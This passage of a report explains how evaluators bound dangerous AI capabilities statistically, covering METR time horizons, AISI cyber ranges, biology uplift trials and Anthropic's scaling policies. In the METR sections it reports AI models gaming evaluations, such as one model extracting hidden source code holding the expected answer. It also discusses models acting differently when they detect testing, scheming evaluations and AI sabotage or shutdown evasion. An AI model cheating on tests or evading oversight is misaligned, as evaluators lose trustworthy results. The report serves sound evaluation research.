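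The control has to resemble the model under test. If the new model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation and the control does not, the measured q₁ will be too high. A capability that no model has shown yet has no natural control, though a human expert who completes the task can at least prove that the task is possible. Measuring q₀ is harder, because evaluators would need a model they already know to be acceptable. To be cautious, Kaur uses an upper bound on q₀, which makes a failed run weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

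### Partial progress on long tasks

A pass-or-fail score reveals little about models' capability on a task that none of them finishes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the takeover, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished but averaged 16 steps.

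Scored pass-or-fail, the ten failures by Opus 4.6 give an upper bound of about 26% on its success rate. A model that failed ten times without ever getting past the first step would have the same bound, even though it would be much further from a working attack.

Small improvements on individual steps can make a large difference to the whole task. Suppose a model had to complete 32 equally hard steps in order and failed at its first mistake. With a 90% success rate on each step, it would finish 3% of attempts. At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 98% it would finish 52%. A model that often gets halfway may therefore need only a modest improvement to finish.

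Real steps are not equally hard, and a single obstacle can hide what a model could do beyond it. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators could test that ability directly by starting the model past the obstacle, which would also represent an attacker who can do the first part without AI.

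In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, but finishing Cooling Tower showed that the newer version could do something AISI had not seen any model do. An upper bound calculated for the older version would not have applied to the newer one.

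Evaluators have also tried to estimate a model's chance of finishing a task from its partial progress. In the milestone method, they start the model many times from each intermediate point, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates. If a task has four stages and the model passes each 30% of the time, the estimated chance of finishing is 0.8%. At that rate, seeing one success would take about 120 full attempts on average.

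Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that such estimates tended to be too low. They compared the milestone method with 100 full attempts at each of ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. When they counted an attempt as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the observed success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for just one task. When they counted every correct final answer, it fell outside the interval for seven. The method missed solutions that skipped a milestone or took the milestones in another order, which an attacker could also use.

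Højmark and colleagues also tested a method in which an expert helps the model at each step. The model ranks several possible actions, starting with the one it considers most likely, and the expert picks the first that would make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even picking the top choice halves the estimate, so a model that needed no real help over ten steps would get an estimate of about 0.1%. The method's estimates were too low for every task and bore little relation to the true rates.

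Underestimates like these could cause false clearances. Evaluators can get an upper bound from a single step more safely if the attack cannot succeed without that step. The whole attack can then succeed no more often than the step does, so if 60 attempts at the step all fail, the 4.9% bound for the step also applies to the whole attack. Evaluators would still have to show that there is no way around the step.

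### Whether the tasks stand for the real activity

Using any proxy task to rule out a danger depends on a similar assumption. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart require that a model that fails the proxy also be unable to do the dangerous task. Evidence from other tests suggests that experts can be wrong about which skills are necessary.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compared two sets of tests on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. The first set measured reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know, skills that Apollo had expected models to need for scheming (covertly working against their developers' aims). The second set measured scheming more directly.

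The skill tests predicted the scheming results poorly, and the hardest versions were useless or misleading. In one of them, a model had to work out that a filter was changing its words, but even very capable models often didn't check. A model could therefore score low because it missed that one insight, even if it generally had the skill. Apollo Research considers the analysis less rigorous than a published paper and notes that its scheming tests measured both willingness and ability. It still advises evaluators to measure the capability directly when they can.

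A test can also be easier than the real activity, but this is less of a problem when the goal is to rule out a danger. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If a model cannot take over an undefended network, it probably cannot take over a similar one with defenders. But taking over an undefended network does not prove that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

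Tests made of prompts have the same limitation. Kaur points out that a clean result bounds the rate of harmful answers only for prompts drawn from the same source as the test. If the model gives harmful answers only in a language the test omits, the bound could be very low even though most users of that language receive harmful answers. When she compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not measure how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

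### Safety margins

Since evaluators cannot eliminate these errors, they can require a safety margin, a gap between the upper bound and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the evaluators think that better elicitation could double the success rate. They would clear the model only if the bound was below 5%, which takes at least 59 trials without a success instead of 29. To cover the fourteenfold improvement seen with GPT-4 Turbo, they would need more than 400. No statistical rule can determine how large the margin should be, because the trials contain no information about methods the evaluators did not try.

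The wider argument for clearing a model can also include a margin. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, a model was sufficiently far below a threshold if it was unlikely to reach that threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving models after training.

The policy assumed that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards or steal the model, so Anthropic had to test versions without the safety training that could hide a capability. At a minimum, it had to train these versions to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It also had to consider what realistic attackers could achieve with scaffolding, further training and expert prompts, and check that poor results came from the model rather than a badly designed test.

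The margin included headroom for improvements after testing. Someone might modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, or steal it and improve it. Anthropic had to forecast informally how much results might improve before the next full round of tests. Either six months of progress in elicitation or a large enough gain in the model's performance required a new round. Anthropic acknowledged that these future effects were very difficult to estimate, so the size of the headroom was largely a matter of judgement.

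For AI research, the policy used an easier task as a margin. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. To rule this out, the company considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This works only if a model would master those tasks before it could replace a researcher. An assumption of this kind failed in Apollo's comparison.

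Evaluators can check afterwards whether a margin was large enough. METR recommends asking another team to try to improve the score substantially and comparing the original forecast with what the model later achieves. A developer that published the results of both checks would give outsiders some basis for judging its next margin.

### Can an evaluation ever give an upper bound on capability?

Barnett and Thiergart believe that no margin fully solves the problem, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails tests of several component skills could also learn enough of them from information it finds during a task to carry out the whole attack.

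A developer could claim that someone with a stated set of tools and a budget of 100 million tokens would succeed in at most 4.9% of attempts. This limit is useful if the likely attackers have no more than those tools and that budget. A developer rarely needs to prove that a model could never do something under any conditions. The claim has to include the budget because AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the test's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected further gains beyond it.

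Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. For misuse, they agree that only the capabilities people can elicit matter, so evaluators could in principle assess the risk if they were better at elicitation than the attackers. Evaluators might achieve this by testing and fine-tuning versions without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to download. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators could match a well-resourced government, and think that evaluations in 2024, when they wrote, fell well short of what was needed.

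A bound with stated resources is therefore most useful when a developer offers a model through its own service, because the developer can then limit what users spend, run new tests when elicitation improves, and withdraw the model. If it releases the model for download, it can't do any of these things, and attackers can keep improving the model for years.

The reply is weakest for an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. Such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator had found, and a bound on what human attackers can elicit would not cover those abilities.

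## Upper bounds on time horizon and human uplift

The bounds discussed so far apply to a model's success rate on a task. Evaluators also measure time horizon and uplift. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Uplift is how much a model improves people's performance compared with a control group that works without it. Evaluators can calculate upper bounds on both, but this takes more assumptions than bounding a success rate from independent trials.

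### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The 110 minutes is how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually much faster. The current test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a skilled person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

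METR then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. It is equivalent to

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the model's results most likely, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

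Two models can have the same horizon and very different curves. These both have a horizon of four hours.

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate, β = 1 | Success rate, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

The second model is less reliable on short tasks but completes one in five 64-hour tasks. A model can therefore complete some tasks longer than the upper bound on its 50% horizon, which matters if a single success could cause serious harm.

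The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is also an average over tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Resampling and the longest tasks

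METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, the resampling method described earlier for clustered tasks. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way. It fits a new curve to the resampled results, records the horizon, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. Its upper end serves as a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence, though the bound is approximate, unlike the Clopper-Pearson bound.

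The upper end of the interval depends on the long tasks that the model fails, because only those failures pull the curve down. If only three tasks do this, a simple redraw of 228 tasks with replacement would leave out all three about 4.9% of the time. Those redraws would give very high horizons, and would alone fill the top 2.5% that sets the upper end.

Adding long tasks helps tighten the upper bound. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose only slightly, from 4.8 hours to 5.3, but the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 21.1 hours to 12.2.

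The update was also a weak test of the old intervals, since 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. METR lists seven models with both an old and a new estimate. No new estimate was above the upper end of that model's old interval, although GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

Newer models soon reached the limits of the larger suite. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the 55-hour upper bound depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the longest task.

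### What the interval leaves out

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the tasks METR keeps private. Most of the gap came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but only to the extent that the tasks in the suite resemble the ones METR could have chosen.

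The upper bound on a model's time horizon doesn't account for the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The original curve had to be shallow to fit occasional failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, which gives a longer horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

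The task lengths are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

All of these corrections would lower the estimated horizon, so leaving them out makes an upper bound more cautious. Faulty tasks make the bound less cautious because they lower the estimate. When METR removed seven problematic tasks from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Weak elicitation would also make the estimate too low.

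### Comparing a horizon with a danger level

METR used that evaluation to assess two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. But METR also wanted to cover models OpenAI might develop over the next six months, so it needed an upper bound on future time horizons.

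To get an upper bound, METR estimated both the current horizon and its growth rate in each bootstrap redraw. It extended the trend from 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI was already using an equally capable model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of these projections reached 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, which it judged to be less than either danger would require.

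This looks like a clearance, since the upper bound is below a danger level. However, METR named only a horizon it considered too low to be dangerous, not the one at which danger would begin. It chose 20 hours partly for practical reasons. A model with that horizon would still fail about half of 20-hour tasks, and METR expected it to fail more than a fifth of day-long ones. AI agents also tend to do worse in messy real situations than on tests. METR pointed to agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

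The projection assumed no breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. The 97.5% figure covers only the uncertainty in METR's own data.

### When the model cheats

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model passed the task by exploiting a flaw in the test. It found 14 such attempts out of 385 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as failures lowered the upper end of the interval from 10 hours to 6. Even when METR counted them as successes and removed the seven problematic tasks, the upper end was 17.4 hours, which was still below 20 hours but did not allow for six months of growth.

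In June 2026, the measurement was almost useless because the result again depended on how METR treated cheating attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
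|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The largest number, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

METR's standard treatment is sensible for an estimate, since the model did not do the work. For an upper bound it is the least cautious of the three, because it assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have. As with refusals, evaluators would learn more by fixing the flaw and running the task again.

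Even the lowest upper end, 40 hours, is twice the level that METR had considered safe seven months earlier. METR did not describe any of the three estimates as robust, but it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgement on the model's other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may be reasonable, but METR gave no error rate for it.

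### An upper bound on a ratio

A time horizon describes what a model can do alone. For some dangers, especially biological weapons, developers are more concerned about how much a model would help a person. Uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have access to the model with a control group who don't. Few developers had published such a study by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven companies at that time and listed one only for Anthropic.

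Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's estimate was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

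An upper bound supports that caution. Anthropic's text gives no interval for the ratio, but its published scores allow a rough calculation. Let A be the average score of the assisted group and C the average of the control group. If the true ratio is R, then A and R × C should differ only by chance. As with the Clopper-Pearson method, the upper bound is the largest ratio that the data do not rule out. With a bell-curve approximation, it is the value of R that solves

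R × C − A = 1.645 × √(SE_A² + R² × SE_C²),

where SE_A and SE_C are the standard errors of the two averages. Statisticians call this Fieller's method.

The answer depends on what "±" means, which the trial description does not specify. The first row of the table assumes nine people in each group.

| Meaning of "±" | 95% upper bound, Opus 4 | 95% upper bound, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 3.6 | 2.4 |
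| 95% margin of error | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Standard error | 17.6 | 11.8 |

The upper bound for Opus 4 is above 2.8 under all three readings. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic did clear, it is below 2.8 only under the first. Anthropic had other evidence for clearing Sonnet 4, but it also noted that the Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. The bound would therefore not apply to the released version.

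These bounds are far above the estimates because the control group's average is low and uncertain, and the calculation divides by it. If the true control average were 15% instead of 25%, the uplift from Opus 4 would be 4.2 instead of 2.5. Raising the Opus 4 group's average by the same amount, from 63% to 73%, would increase the uplift only to 2.9.

Larger groups would lower the bound slowly. If "±" is the standard deviation and the averages stay the same, quadrupling each group to 36 people would lower the Opus 4 bound from 3.6 to 3.0, and getting it below 2.8 would take about 83 per group.

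Ratios have another limitation when scores cannot exceed 100%. With a control average of 25%, even perfect plans from everyone in the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of only 4. The estimate could have reached 5, the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, only if the control group had scored 20% or less. Developers can avoid this by choosing a task hard enough that the control group scores low, or by also setting a limit on the assisted group's score.

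The scores measure danger only indirectly. All participants made critical errors, so a score of 63% did not mean that a plan had a 63% chance of working. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are much weaker evidence than real attempts, which require materials, persistence and practical skill.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those practical skills in 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each participant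 was in.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which alone would suggest that AI slightly reduced success, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

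The interval is wide despite the larger groups because so few people succeeded. When successes are rare, the upper end of a 95% interval for a ratio is roughly

ratio × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)),

where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. With four and five successes, this gives about 2.9, close to the 2.62 that Hong and colleagues obtained with a more accurate method. With 40 and 50 successes and the same ratio, it would give 1.2. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, the ratio would have had no upper bound at all.

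The researchers sized the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but fewer participants did. They calculated that, at the control group's observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result if AI truly doubled the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI does not help.

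An absolute threshold would have been easier to test. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound for 4 successes in 77 is 11.5%, so the trial is good evidence that fewer than one in eight such novices would finish the core tasks with these models. This bound doesn't depend on the control group, but it doesn't show how much of the success is due to AI.

Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end happens to match the one for the main outcome.) The analysis therefore rules out a threefold effect on a typical task at the 97.5% level, but not a twofold effect. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

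This bound is less secure than one from the planned analysis because Hong and colleagues built the model after seeing that few people had succeeded, and because a Bayesian result depends partly on its prior. Several other versions of the model that they tried gave broadly similar overall estimates. The participants' progress also suggests that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though it did not finish the core tasks more often.

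AI's effect on a whole project could exceed the limit on its effect per task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by almost six. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32 with an upper limit of 2.35, so there is no sign of such compounding within the trial. But a real project would include steps the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

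The upper limit of 2.62 is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but it would be a poor basis for clearing a model. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved since the trial ended in August 2025.

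## What to do when the result is inconclusive

In the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, the threshold of 2.8 lay between the lower and upper bounds, so the data did not establish whether uplift was above or below the threshold. Anthropic still had to decide how to release the model. Waiting for better data would not have avoided the decision, because Anthropic would have had to choose whether to keep the model in use in the meantime.

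Some safety policies have a precautionary rule that the developer must treat a model as above the threshold unless its upper bound is below it. With a 10% threshold, a model that succeeds once in 30 trials has an upper bound of 14.9%, so it gets the same safeguards as a model that succeeds in 20 of the 30.

The opposite default is to restrict a model only if the lower bound is above the threshold. A compromise is to add interim safeguards and run more trials.

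### Who gains from a larger test

The table shows how often each of two models would keep its ordinary safeguards under the precautionary rule and under the opposite default. The models' true success rates are 2% and 20%, and the threshold is 10%.

| Trials | Precautionary rule, 2% model | Precautionary rule, 20% model | Opposite default, 2% model | Opposite default, 20% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
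| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 61 | 88% | 0.02% | over 99.9% | 30% |

Under the precautionary rule, a developer that believes its model is safe has a reason to pay for a larger test. If an inconclusive result instead counts as safe, developers have a reason to test less, because every extra trial of a dangerous model makes restrictions more likely. A regulator or another outsider would then have to insist on the tests and probably pay for them.

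Under the precautionary rule, a developer that expects its model to fail can apply the safeguards and skip the test. This protects the public, but nobody learns how capable the model is.

If the interim safeguards in the middle course are undemanding and have no end date, a developer has little incentive to finish the test and could leave it incomplete for years. A workable version would fix the number of further trials and require full safeguards if those trials end without clearing the model. It would also need one of the methods for repeated testing described earlier.

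### How much evidence the costs call for

Kaur derives the strength of evidence needed for release from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. On average, releasing the model is the cheaper choice when

P(dangerous, given the data) × L ≤ P(acceptable, given the data).

This is the same as requiring the odds that the model is dangerous to be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is how probable the result is from a dangerous model compared with an acceptable one. The developer should therefore release the model only if Λ is no higher than

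τ = 1/(L × O₀).

In Kaur's earlier example, the regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay (L = 100) and starts from even odds (O₀ = 1), so τ is 0.01. The result must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. With an elevated rate of 1%, that took 915 harmless answers.

The formula also shows when a precautionary default makes sense. A test that provides no information has a Λ of 1, so the developer should release the model only if L × O₀ is 1 or less. If L is 100, the developer would have to be about 99% sure that the model was acceptable before testing it. If both errors were equally harmful, the developer would only have to think the model more likely acceptable than dangerous, and releasing by default would often be right.

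An inconclusive result usually provides some information. For example, one success in 30 trials is 2.4 times as likely from a model with a 2% success rate as from one with a 10% rate. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, this result lowers the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to about 30%, which is still far too high for release if L is 100.

The number of consecutive failures that would justify release depends heavily on L and the prior odds. The values below are for the same two rates.

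| Cost ratio L | 10% chance beforehand that the model is dangerous | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 28 | 53 |
| 100 | 29 | 55 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 82 | 107 |

Raising L tenfold adds about 27 failures. Building more capable models roughly corresponds to moving from left to right. A clean result that was strong enough for one model may be too weak for its successor, because the successor was more likely to be dangerous before testing.

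The usual 95% bound, which is set without this calculation, clears a model after 29 straight failures. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, that is enough evidence only when the chance of danger was about 10% or less before testing. If the chance was 50%, 29 failures leave a 7.8% chance that the model has the 10% success rate, and the expected harm from releasing it is still more than eight times the expected harm from delay. Two successes in 61 trials also clear the model, but that result reduces the odds of danger only by a factor of six.

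These figures assume that the model has one of only two success rates. If the acceptable rate is 5% instead of 2%, the number of failures in the middle of the table rises from 55 to 86. The formula is therefore better for checking whether a decision fits someone's stated beliefs than for producing a single correct sample size.

Kaur's formula compares only release and delay. Adding interim safeguards changes the answer. Suppose they prevent 90% of the harm and cost a fifth as much as a full delay, which prevents all of it. With L at 100 and even prior odds, the cheapest choice after a run of failures would be:

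- full delay after 29 failures or fewer;
- interim safeguards after 30 to 71;
- ordinary release after 72 or more.

Without the interim option, ordinary release would have been the better choice after 55 failures. A good interim option therefore lets a developer release the model sooner, but the developer then needs more evidence to remove the extra safeguards.

### Cut-offs for diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar middle course for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Its guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) covered the risk of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The guidance was not legally binding, and companies could propose another approach.

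A company compared the rate of these events in patients taking the new drug with the rate in a control group. The decision depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates. When the guidance came out, Pink Sheet (2008), a trade publication, described the consequences. Years later, the FDA listed both cut-offs in its questions to an advisory committee.

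| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Not enough evidence for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval possible, but the FDA may require a further trial afterwards |
| Below 1.3 | A further trial may not be necessary |

A drug with no effect on cardiovascular risk could easily miss either cut-off in a small trial. If the two groups are the same size and the true ratio is 1, the number of events a company needs for a 90% chance of getting below a cut-off R is roughly

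4 × (1.96 + 1.28)²/(ln R)².

This gives about 120 events for a cut-off of 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. The guidance therefore let a company sell its drug after collecting about a fifth of the evidence, provided it went on to collect the rest.

The cut-offs also gave companies a reason to enrol patients at high cardiovascular risk, who have more events and so make the interval narrower. Another Pink Sheet article had the headline *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients*. If the FDA had instead restricted only drugs with a statistically significant increase in risk, companies would have had a reason to enrol healthy patients, because a trial with few events rarely shows a significant increase.

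None of the later outcome trials found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), according to *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for New Type 2 Diabetes* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Some trials found that the drugs reduced cardiovascular risk, and the FDA approved two of them, Jardiance and Victoza, for preventing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's advisers reviewed the trials in October 2018. In March 2020, the FDA (2020) announced a draft to replace the 2008 guidance, which Pink Sheet called "controversial". The draft put more emphasis on longer exposure to the drug and more diverse trial participants.

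The FDA learned that the drugs were safe in this respect because drug companies ran the extra trials, which also revealed benefits. The companies could still reasonably call the trials an expensive false alarm, but they were able to meet the cut-offs, and the accumulated results gave the FDA grounds to relax its demands.

AI developers may find it harder to earn that kind of relief. A drug stays the same after approval, so earlier evidence about it still applies, but AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones. A clean record for the old models is weak evidence about the new ones.

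### Anthropic's rule and Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and test whether the model also needed the next level, ASL-4.

Anthropic's policy required test results, strong elicitation, and a compelling case that the company had identified the most likely and most serious routes to harm and that no untested route carried substantial risk. It did not set a statistical bound. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

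Anthropic expected the rule to cause false alarms. It warned in a footnote that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk even though its models had not been shown to be close to a threshold.

If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures such as blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model for a particular subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. These measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards, unlike the interim safeguards in the earlier example, but were faster or simpler to introduce. If they were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

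In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but could not rule it out because the model had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. The company had started preparing the protections while Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, which made it easier to be cautious when the Opus 4 result was inconclusive. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. It planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

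A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one treated as if it had. The safeguards were the same, but only a company that has shown its model to be dangerous can use that evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

Anthropic gave inconclusive results as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. It described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It had applied the safeguards as a precaution, and found that it could make only a weak case for industry-wide action while it was uncertain about the risk.

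### What replaced the rule

The "act as though" rule does not appear in versions 3.1 and 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in April and July respectively. These newer versions treat inconclusive results differently for different dangers.

For automated AI research, an inconclusive result now leaves the threshold unmet, a reversal of the earlier default. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the threshold as met "if we determine" that models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The requirement for an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports depends on the same determination.

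The acceleration test also became harder to meet between the two versions. In April, Anthropic required twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it also required twice the fastest rate it had observed over at least three generations of models without such help. The trend also had to be likely to lead to further acceleration, rather than just capable of it. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

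Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against existing biological and chemical weapons, whatever the next test shows. This avoids the problem of inconclusive results, because the company no longer needs to show that a model is safe or dangerous before deciding on those safeguards.

An AI system meets the threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI if it is widely trusted, has extensive access, and it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. An evaluator who cannot rule out that ability may therefore already have shown that the model meets the threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen, and accepts that this argument may at first rest mainly on the limits of the model's capabilities.

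That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it regardless of what competitors do. It promises a risk report every three to six months, including its view on whether it has crossed the thresholds. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but says it might pause in other cases.

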